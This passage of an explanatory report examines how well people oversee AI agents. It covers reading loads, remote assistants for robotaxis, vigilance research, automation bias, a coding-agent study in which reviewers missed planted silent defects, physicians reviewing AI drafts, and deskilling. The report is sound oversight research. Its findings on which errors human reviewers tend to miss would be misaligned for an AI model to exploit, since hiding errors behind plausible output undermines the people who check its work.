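Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. They converted the output into words, at three-quarters of a word per token (the unit of text a model produces), and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department:

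| Department | Hours to read a week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who did nothing but read could get through about 9 percent of the output, which rules out full review in engineering. Much of the output needs no reader, such as intermediate steps and drafts that the agent later replaced. But 250 words a minute is a speed for easy prose, and checking code or a contract takes longer. The hours therefore measure the volume of output, not how much review it requires.

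Engineers kept producing more even though some output went unread. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that code changes per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. The researchers also compared agent-written code with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the project. People deleted or reversed the two at similar rates. This is moderately reassuring, but engineers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault, so the comparison misses undetected defects. Engineers may also have given the agents the safer tasks.

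A support desk has far less to read, but reading an average Taobao chat at 250 words a minute would still take 48 seconds of the invented desk's one-minute review, leaving 12 seconds to open the order.

### Driverless cars and their remote assistants

Driverless taxis are a closer test of frontline work, because the staff who assist them help run a daily service. *Advice, not control* (2026), a post by the American robotaxi company Waymo, reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars as of 17 February 2026. That is about 43 cars per assistant, a far higher ratio than in any of the robot experiments.

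The assistants have a narrower job than the operators in those experiments, and they don't watch the cars. When a car can't interpret something, it sends a question, an assistant answers it, and the driving software may accept or reject the advice. A separate team in the United States handles collisions and emergency services. The ratio therefore applies to resolving escalations, and would be a poor guide for an employer whose staff must also approve actions or monitor live cases.

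If all 3,000 cars were on the road and each request took one minute, the fan-out formula would allow each car one request every 43 minutes. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars complete over 400,000 rides in that time, so the average ride can take up at most about 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time. The true figure should be well below that, because some assistants must be kept free to answer requests quickly.

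Nobody outside the companies can check how often remote staff step in to help driverless vehicles. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office on its inquiry into seven driverless-vehicle companies, says that all seven refused to disclose this. Waymo gives the typical one-way delay on its connection as 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad, but these figures exclude the time a car spends waiting for a free assistant.

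Several of the companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to stop safely, typically by pulling over, if they can't reach an assistant in time. This makes a delay less dangerous, but it doesn't protect against a wrong answer. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo had said its software could reject bad advice, but in this case it did not. Markey's office says the assistant may have been looking at outdated information, but the cause is not known.

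A ratio of 43 to 1 also depends on cars needing help at different times. A power cut or a flooded road can stop dozens of them at once, and the queueing formulas above, which treat requests as independent, would then underestimate the wait. Support desks have the same problem. If a company changes its refund rules and nobody updates the agent's instructions, the agent may fail on hundreds of contacts the next morning, and those it escalates will join the queue together.

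## Can people stay alert for rare errors?

The staffing calculations above treat every minute of review as equally effective, whether it comes at the start of a shift or the end. Psychologists have doubted this since the 1940s. They have found that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement, which they have measured mostly with lights, tones and dials. Reviewing mostly correct output brings other problems too. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even when they are fresh, and they may watch a machine less closely when it has been steadily reliable.

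### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They missed more signals as a watch went on, despite their long training and strong reasons to stay alert. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published his results in 1948.

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes an experiment in which people watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report it. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break. Detection fell after the first 30 minutes and stayed low for those who kept watching, but those who took the break recovered completely.

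Shalev calls the decline drastic. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on this research written with tank crews in mind, puts it at about 10 percent after half an hour, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. These are group averages, and individuals seldom follow such a smooth curve, so the experiment does not show how long any particular worker can safely keep watch.

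Two more groups watched the clock for two hours. One was also waiting for a telephone message. These observers generally did worse until the message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their detection then rose sharply. The other group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and the experimenter told them to expect more signals then. The warning had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, treats the telephone call as an interruption, like the break, and adds that feedback on performance could also reduce or remove the decline. Reviewers of agent output usually lack this feedback, because nobody reports the silent defects they miss.

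Many later experiments found the same decline. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals. For signals that stayed still, the loss was fast, small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals, such as Mackworth's pointer, produced larger losses. Teichner attributed the extra loss to tired eyes, so it should matter less to someone reading text. Teichner also thought the studies were weak, because most gave people little practice and few established how well they could detect the signal before the task began.

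### Why detection falls

A reviewer who flags a wrong output scores a hit, and one who lets it through has made a miss. Flagging a good output is a false alarm. Early researchers mostly counted hits, but a person can score fewer hits for two different reasons. They may have become worse at telling wrong outputs from good ones, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or they may have raised their threshold, so that an output has to look more suspicious before they flag it. Signal detection theory separates the two with the formula

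sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a distance along the normal curve.

Suppose a reviewer starts the shift by catching 80 percent of errors and flagging 10 percent of good outputs. Their sensitivity is 2.1. If they later catch 70 percent of errors and flag 5.5 percent of good outputs, their sensitivity is still 2.1, and only their threshold for flagging has changed. If they catch 70 percent but still flag 10 percent, their sensitivity has dropped to 1.8.

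There are three main explanations of the decline. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews the first two. According to the depletion account, watching is hard work and uses up mental resources that do not quickly recover. The evidence for this is that the decline is often steeper when the signal is harder to make out, and that sleep loss makes it worse. According to the underload account, the work is too monotonous to hold people's attention, so their minds wander. In some experiments, people did worse on an easy monitoring task than on one combined with a second task, and they reported more mind-wandering as the session went on.

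The third explanation is that observers raise their threshold for reporting a signal. They start out expecting more signals than there are, and demand stronger evidence as they learn how rare signals are. The psychologist A. Craig analyzed 30 published studies and found that this adjustment accounted for much of the decline.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of responses. Depletion should lower sensitivity, while a higher threshold should reduce both hits and false alarms. Mind-wandering should cause lapses, periods when the person responds to nothing. Because lapses also reduce both hits and false alarms, they are easy to mistake for a combination of lower sensitivity and a higher threshold.

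Studies have disagreed about whether observers lose sensitivity or only adopt a stricter threshold. In 1977, John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded that observers consistently adopted a stricter threshold and usually kept their sensitivity. A 1995 analysis by See and colleagues covered 42 later studies and found some loss of sensitivity in most of their 138 experimental conditions. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that the tasks were often too easy for the sensitivity formula to work. If observers hardly ever raise a false alarm, that rate cannot fall any further, and a stricter threshold then looks like lost sensitivity. They asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and included words for other creatures as decoys. When they compared only the responses to targets and decoys, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and the stricter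 threshold remained.

*The vigilance decrement* accepts that false-alarm rates near zero can create this illusion but rejects the idea that sensitivity never falls. Early studies with a newer method, which varies the strength of the signal, found all three changes. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies with the same method confirmed only the stricter threshold and the lapses. Those two now have the best support. Still, learning that signals are rare can hardly be the full explanation, since Mackworth's observers recovered after a half-hour break, when they presumably still knew that signals on the clock were rare.

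### Rare targets

People can miss rare things even when they haven't been watching for long. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, observers did a search task loosely modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people gave up each search sooner after a long run of correctly answering that nothing was there.

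Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), offered a less worrying explanation. Twenty people looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. Ten had only one chance to answer, and they missed 10 percent of the tools when half the images contained one and 31 percent when 2 percent did. The other ten could press a key to correct their previous answer. They missed 4 percent when tools were common and 10 percent when they were rare, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few people. In many of the misses, people had apparently seen the tool but pressed the wrong key because they answered too quickly.

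Participants in that experiment took less than three seconds per answer on average. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and that a large radiology study found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. Reading a whole support chat takes about as long as reading an X-ray, but someone approving a queue of small refunds may work as fast as baggage screeners, who take three to five seconds a bag. A correction key would not help once the refund had been paid.

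The frequency of each kind of error matters too. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches. The searchers were playing a game in which they looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to see. Even so, a reviewer's overall catch rate could be misleading. An agent might often word a reply badly but pay the wrong account only once in several thousand cases. A reviewer who reliably catches the bad wording may have little chance of catching the wrong payment.

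### A worked example with rare errors

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 2 percent are wrong. The reviewer catches 40 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good outputs. Then the company installs an agent that gets only 0.2 percent wrong, and both of the reviewer's rates stay the same.

| | 2% wrong | 0.2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 2 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 0.8 |
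| Errors passed | 12 | 1.2 |
| Good outputs flagged | 49 | 49.9 |
| All flags | 57 | 50.7 |
| Flags that are correct | 14% | 1.6% |

One flag in seven is correct with the first agent, compared with about one in 63 with the second. The reviewer raises nearly as many flags with the second agent, but almost all of them are wrong, so whoever has to deal with them will probably start to ignore them.

The reviewer also goes much longer between real catches. At one minute per output, the reviewer makes one about every two hours with the first agent and every 21 hours with the second. If each shift includes 400 minutes of reviewing, that is about three catches per shift with the first agent and one every three shifts with the second.

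A more suspicious reviewer would catch more errors, but would also raise more false alarms unless they got better at telling good outputs from bad. By the sensitivity formula, a reviewer with these rates who lowered their threshold enough to catch 14 of the first agent's 20 errors would also flag 189 good outputs.

A reviewer can reasonably become less suspicious with the better agent. This reviewer flags 40 percent of wrong outputs and 5 percent of good ones. When 2 percent of outputs are wrong, a flag is worth following up, at least if errors are serious. When only 0.2 percent are wrong, the same suspicion is weak evidence of an error. A reviewer who notices this will wait for stronger evidence before flagging an output, and so will miss more of the few errors left.

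If the reviewers' catch rate halved to 20 percent, they would catch 0.4 errors per 1,000 outputs and miss 1.6. Customers would still be far better off than with the first agent, when 12 errors got through. But that improvement would come entirely from the agent, and the company would be paying for almost 42 hours of review for each error caught.

### Reliable machines and divided attention

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared how well people monitor automation whose reliability stays constant and automation whose reliability varies during the session. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing failures of the constant system. The researchers called this complacency and drew lessons from it for the design of aircraft cockpits.

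The effect appeared only when people had other tasks besides monitoring. When they only had to monitor, they noticed failures very efficiently, whether reliability stayed constant or varied. Complacency in this experiment therefore looks like a decision about where to direct attention. People with several tasks neglected the one that had not been causing problems, which is reasonable only while no problems occur.

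In the laboratory, people became complacent when they handled several tasks at once, as a support worker with three chats does. They did not when checking was their only task, as it is for a worker who only reviews closed cases, but a laboratory session is much shorter than a week of that work. Language-model agents also tend to be reliable on some kinds of case and poor on others. This unevenness might keep workers alert if they can see the failures, but if they can't, the agent will appear consistently reliable.

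People who use AI agents described similar choices in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). They said they checked less when the stakes seemed low, time was short, the task did not interest them or they trusted the AI. Some did this deliberately, to save effort for something else. One participant asked an agent to implement something, checked a few functions and carried on without reading the code. Sometimes people did not notice at the time that they were checking less. The interviews cannot show how many errors got through as a result, but they suggest that asking reviewers whether they are still paying attention is an unreliable way to find out.

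### Boredom

Researchers have to measure boredom separately from the vigilance decrement, because boredom is a feeling and the decrement is a fall in detections. They mostly measure boredom with questionnaires. The Boredom Proneness Scale measures how easily a person gets bored in general, while the Multidimensional State Boredom Scale measures how bored they feel at the moment. Some experimenters also interrupt the task at intervals to ask whether the person was thinking about it, but this measures mind-wandering, which people can do without being bored.

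According to the underload account, a monotonous task bores people, their attention drifts, and they miss signals. The evidence is better for the last part of this chain than for the first. During a session, people report more straying thoughts and detect fewer signals, but they also get tired and learn how rare the signals are, and any of these could cause the misses. A bored reviewer may still catch most errors if they readily flag possible ones, and even an interested reviewer may miss a kind of error they have never met.

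Hemmerich and colleagues cite two findings that fit a motivational cause. Rewards improve detection, though only briefly, which suggests that people still have some attention to give. Control over the pace of the task also helps. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the decline in vigilance is largely a product of the experiment, because participants are made to keep watch. Many frontline workers are too, so the problem would extend beyond laboratories even if Hancock is right.

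Making the work harder does not reliably keep people alert. In one experiment, alertness declined markedly under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, though other researchers have not always been able to repeat the result.

For an employer, boredom scores are therefore no substitute for counting misses. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching how long reviews take. Attention may be fading if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if complicated cases take no longer than simple ones. There is some laboratory support for this, since Fleck and Mitroff found that people had been answering about a quarter of a second faster before a miss than before a hit. But practice also makes reviewers faster, and a shorter review by an experienced claims handler may be just as good. Seeded errors, discussed later, would measure the misses directly. (Boredom can also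 make a job unpleasant without affecting accuracy, which is a separate question.)

### How much of this applies to office review?

Mackworth's observers watched for an event that was over in a second, whereas a reviewer can reread the agent's output on the screen. That difference may be decisive, because the British attention researcher Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals remain in view. Reviewers checking closed chats should then be fairly safe from this decline. Watching live chats is closer to Mackworth's task because, although the messages stay on the screen, the reviewer can only step in before the customer leaves.

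Office work is also more complex, and experiments on complexity have had mixed results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline. In another experiment, monitoring just three displays made the decline worse, and it began with the first signals. Even the people who showed no decline missed a good many signals throughout. A support desk could likewise have a catch rate that is steady all day but too low from the start.

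High stakes and experience may help people stay alert. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which readers' ability to detect cancer did not fall over time. They also cite studies of automated driving and military surveillance that did find declines, so the problem does occur in realistic settings. However, driving and surveillance mostly involve watching events live, while a mammogram, like a closed chat, does not change during review.

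Recent research on AI agents describes how people supervise them but provides little evidence about the decline in alertness itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. About 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation, so the quality of that evaluation matters a great deal. But 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, which is very different from watching a clock for two hours. The same paper cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects. Their checks were too general to reveal the defects, a problem that rest breaks would not solve.

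Neither that experiment nor *Looks Fine to Me* tracked the same reviewers' catch rates through a working day. Such evidence is scarce partly because rare errors take so much rechecking to find. To test whether reviewers miss more in the afternoon, a researcher might want at least 100 missed errors, each with the time of the review. At the rates in the worked example, finding that many would mean rechecking about 7,900 approved outputs from the first agent, or about 79,000 from the better one, even if the second check caught every error.

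## Do reviewers catch errors that look right?

A rested, unhurried reviewer reading one closed chat avoids most of the problems of a long watch, but can still pass a wrong answer because it looks right. In the Taobao refund case, nothing in the agent's polite message showed that 55 was missing. The most direct test of whether reviewers catch such errors comes from programming, and the closest evidence from frontline work comes from doctors who review AI drafts and advice.

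### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. It can lead to errors of commission, such as a claims handler approving a payout that the agent miscalculated, or errors of omission, such as the handler missing a forged invoice because the agent did not flag it.

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers often measure the pull of a suggested figure with the formula

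weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose a claims handler puts a repair at $1,000, sees the agent's figure of $1,400 and settles on $1,200. The weight of advice is 200/400, or 0.5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way towards advice on average. Moving halfway is generally reasonable if the advice is well meant and independent, so a shift is not in itself a sign of bias. Most reviewers of agent output never make an initial estimate, because they see the agent's answer first. (Requiring one is a possible remedy, discussed later.)

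Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI made them more accurate overall, but in about 7 percent of assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing faulty AI advice. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation, since an expert can judge the same image differently two weeks later. Time pressure did not make reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI.

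The strength of automation bias seems to depend on who is reviewing and why. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online participants on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on work like their own. Some of the bias found in experiments may therefore come from participants who have no reason to check.

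However, experts can also be misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

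### Why polished work invites acceptance

When a person works carelessly, spelling mistakes and missing steps often prompt the reader to look more closely. A language model writes fluently whether or not the content is right, so the reader loses that cue. General-practice trainees in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, named fluent and plausible answers as a possible source of bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* also considers this effect plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

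Passing an automatic test is better evidence that an output is correct than being well written. Suppose 10 of every 100 outputs are wrong, and a test stops 8 of them while passing all the good ones. Only 2 of the 92 outputs that pass are wrong, so the risk of error falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent, and a reviewer can reasonably relax a little. But rerunning the test won't catch the remaining 2 errors. To find them, the reviewer has to think of something the test doesn't check. On a support desk, for example, a test might confirm that a refund went through and was below the limit, but miss that the customer was owed more.

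Accepting an AI suggestion is also less work than correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Showing reviewers more of the agent's work does not necessarily help them catch its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

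### A test with silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me*, the paper with the interviews about when people check less, also reports the 36-person coding-agent experiment mentioned earlier, in which reviewers were overconfident. Each participant used the agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. The program with the silent defect passed the automatic checks participants had to run before handing in their work, while the one with the visible failure did not pass and had a comment pointing to the problem.

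Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 (79 percent) of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, which could have come from a billing department, the program had to combine each member's charges, refunds and cancellations into a total, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants fixed this defect in 9 of 12 attempts. Another program was supposed to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but it also merged classes that followed one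 another without overlapping. Participants fixed that defect in only 1 of 12 attempts, although their average confidence was 4.1 out of 5.

The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Started the task | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
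| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such a targeted check. Hardly anyone relied on the automatic test alone. In the largest group of failures, participants ran general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In five cases, the participant misread evidence of the defect that was on the screen. An employer who records only whether a reviewer ran a check would have counted nearly all of these attempts as diligent.

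Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairs, so the difference does not show that longer reviews would have caught the defects they missed. When participants fixed the defect, they spent 62 percent of the time not typing, compared with 43 percent when they did not fix it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures diligence by keystrokes could therefore rate careful reviewers as less diligent than careless ones.

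More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same holds on a support desk, knowledge of refunds and company procedures should help a reviewer more than experience with the agent.

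Confidence was a poor guide to success, but participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect, though finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough. The researchers learned little from comparing one person's ratings with another's.

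Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28 to 51 percent, while their average confidence barely changed. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of the checks addressed the requirements of the task, and participants more often recognised what they had found. Because everyone received the feedback, the improvement may have come from either feedback or practice.

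A visible failure may also prompt closer checking, at least briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between. The groups were very small, with 12 and 6 people, and the paper treats the result as suggestive. The 9 percent is also hard to explain by fading alertness, which should have returned participants to about the 39 percent they caught when the silent defect came before the visible failure.

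In one respect, errors were probably easier to detect in the experiment than they are at work, because two-thirds of the programs were faulty. But the participants were working on unfamiliar code with little at stake. One said the tasks felt unimportant and did not seem to need much effort.

### Doctors reviewing drafts and advice

Doctors who edit AI replies to patients do almost the same job as support staff who approve an agent's messages. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors. Depending on the draft, 35 to 45 percent of the physicians sent the faulty text unchanged, and 65 to 75 percent failed to deal with the error adequately, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient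 messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, Medical Economics reports. Yet 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

Some of those errors were false statements and others were harmful omissions. Omissions are particularly hard to spot in a fluent draft because the reviewer has to know what should be there.

Reviewers can still miss AI errors after training in the limits of AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six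 recommendations. That group scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the group without planted errors, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

That gap is an average over all six cases. If the groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The trial does not show that faulty advice is worse than no advice, because the comparison group also had AI advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk about the research, incorrectly describes that group as unassisted.

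Evidence from clinics is less worrying. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals at a New York health system and found that they used only 19.4 percent of the AI's draft replies. This low rate suggests that they did not accept drafts blindly, but the system also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, so the professionals may never have read many of the unused drafts carefully. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had received an AI assessment from those of physicians who had not, which suggests that the physicians had not simply copied the AI.

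Review can also remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into medical notes, cites evidence that clinically significant errors fell from 63.6 to 7.8 percent after people checked the notes. Transcription mistakes are often easy to see because a misheard word makes the sentence nonsensical. A clinician who was at the appointment can also compare the note with what they remember. Someone reviewing a closed support chat has no such memory and must open the order to get independent evidence.

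### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The agent's quality may affect how hard people look for errors. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) presents a simple model in which a recruiter can either accept an AI's recommendation or make the effort to find the right answer. If a correct decision is worth 1 and the effort is measured on the same scale, the recruiter makes the effort only when the AI's chance of being wrong is greater than the effort required. The recruiter is always right if the AI is useless, because they always look, and also if it is perfect, even though they never look. Mistakes happen in between, when the AI is good enough to discourage effort but still sometimes wrong.

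To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. They had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from an international skills survey. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had one that was right about 75 percent of the time, 85 percent of the time or almost always, and they knew how accurate theirs was. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus.

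The recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent about 30 seconds on each application. Those with the 85 percent AI spent about 19, roughly the same as those with no AI. This supports the idea that people put in less effort when they have a better AI. The evidence that the better AI also led to worse decisions is much weaker. Recruiters got about 75 percent of yes-or-no decisions right with the weaker AI and 74 percent with the better one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with the weaker AI did better only on a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, and that result was borderline statistically significant.

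Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters with the better AI could have got 85 percent right by copying it. They scored 11 points lower because they overrode good advice more often than they corrected bad advice. Even the recruiters with the almost perfect AI got only about 85 percent right, so more confidence in their own judgement would not have helped them. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two imperfect AIs differed in several phrases as well as the percentages, so the wording may have affected how hard people worked.

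The recruiters have a stronger case for leaving the AI's answer alone than a refund reviewer does. They can learn little about mathematical ability from a job application, however closely they read it, whereas a refund reviewer can usually find the right answer by looking up what the customer paid in the order record.

### When checking less makes sense

People who check less when the stakes are low may be using their time well. A check is worth making if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

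*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

As in the escalation rule, *p* is the chance of an error and *L* is the loss it causes. The new term, *d*, is the chance that the reviewer finds and fixes the error, and *c* is now the cost of the check. In the earlier example of rare errors, the first agent got 2 percent of its outputs wrong and the reviewer caught 40 percent of the errors. If each uncaught error costs $100, a check prevents an average loss of $0.80, so a one-minute check that costs $0.50 is worth making. With the better agent, which got only 0.2 percent wrong, the same check prevents an average loss of $0.08 and is worth making only if an error would cost more than $625.

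The same reasoning applies to how closely to check. Suppose a three-minute check costs $1.50 and catches 80 percent of the errors. With the first agent, it prevents $0.80 more loss than the one-minute check but costs $1.00 more, so the one-minute check is better. If an error costs $1,000, the three-minute check prevents $8.00 more loss and is well worth the extra $1.00.

Reviewers can also spoil good work, as the recruiters did. If a reviewer wrongly changes 1 percent of good outputs and each such change costs $20, these mistakes cost about $0.20 per output. With the better agent, review saves only $0.08 per output, so the company would lose money on it even if the reviewer's time were free.

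The Taobao experiment offers some support for selective checking. Wang and colleagues found that when the agent finished a chat without a handover, customers contacted the company again about the same problem no more often than after similar chats handled by people. They gave ratings almost 0.9 points lower, which the researchers attribute to the agent's manner rather than to unresolved problems. But repeat contacts can miss errors that customers don't notice, such as a refund that is too small.

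This is also the main difficulty in using the formula at work. Reviewers estimate *p* largely from the errors they have seen, which don't include silent defects. An agent that makes only plausible mistakes will appear to make none, and its reviewers will reasonably conclude that they can stop looking. An employer can get a better estimate by having someone check a small random sample against the original records, even where routine checks are not worthwhile according to the formula.

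The reviewer may also have less reason than the customer to look for errors. Alibaba paid its workers only by volume for the chats the agent was allowed to handle, whether or not the workers stepped in, while their pay for other chats also depended on quality. A worker paid this way has little to gain from spending another minute looking for a missing service fee.

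## Do supervisors lose the skills they need?

In the small experiment with silent defects, skilled programmers fixed more defects than beginners, which suggests that a reviewer needs to know how to do the work. Supervisors of agents could lack that knowledge for three reasons. An experienced representative who stops tracing missing fees may get worse at it through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. A recruit who joins after the agent is introduced may never learn to trace a fee. Or the employer may remove that task from the job and hire people who can't do it.

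### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most direct measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before it came into routine use with those performed without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 unassisted examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

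If the patients in the two periods were alike, then in about one in 17 of the later patients the doctors missed adenomas they would have found a few months earlier. The fall in detection persisted after statistical adjustment. But this was a before-and-after comparison in one country, and a change in the mix of patients, the season or some other trend may explain part of the fall.

Three months is also a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like. The endoscopists may have kept the skill but become used to waiting for the marker, so they searched less hard without it. The study cannot distinguish such a habit from a loss of skill, although a person can drop the habit faster than they can relearn the skill.

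*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more.

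| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Pedersen and colleagues expected this gain to last, but once they allowed for differences between patients, the doctors' detection rate afterwards was about the same as at the start, so the doctors had learned nothing measurable from using the software.

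The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, and the trial would have missed a decline confined to growths smaller than 5 millimetres. The software also never raised the experienced Norwegians' detection rate, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The Polish doctors did their unassisted work while the software was in routine use, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish arrangement is closer to that of someone who supervises an agent and works by hand only on the cases it returns.

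Learning with the software may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who trained with it went on to score better on quality measures than those who trained conventionally. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one or two talented people could have produced the difference.

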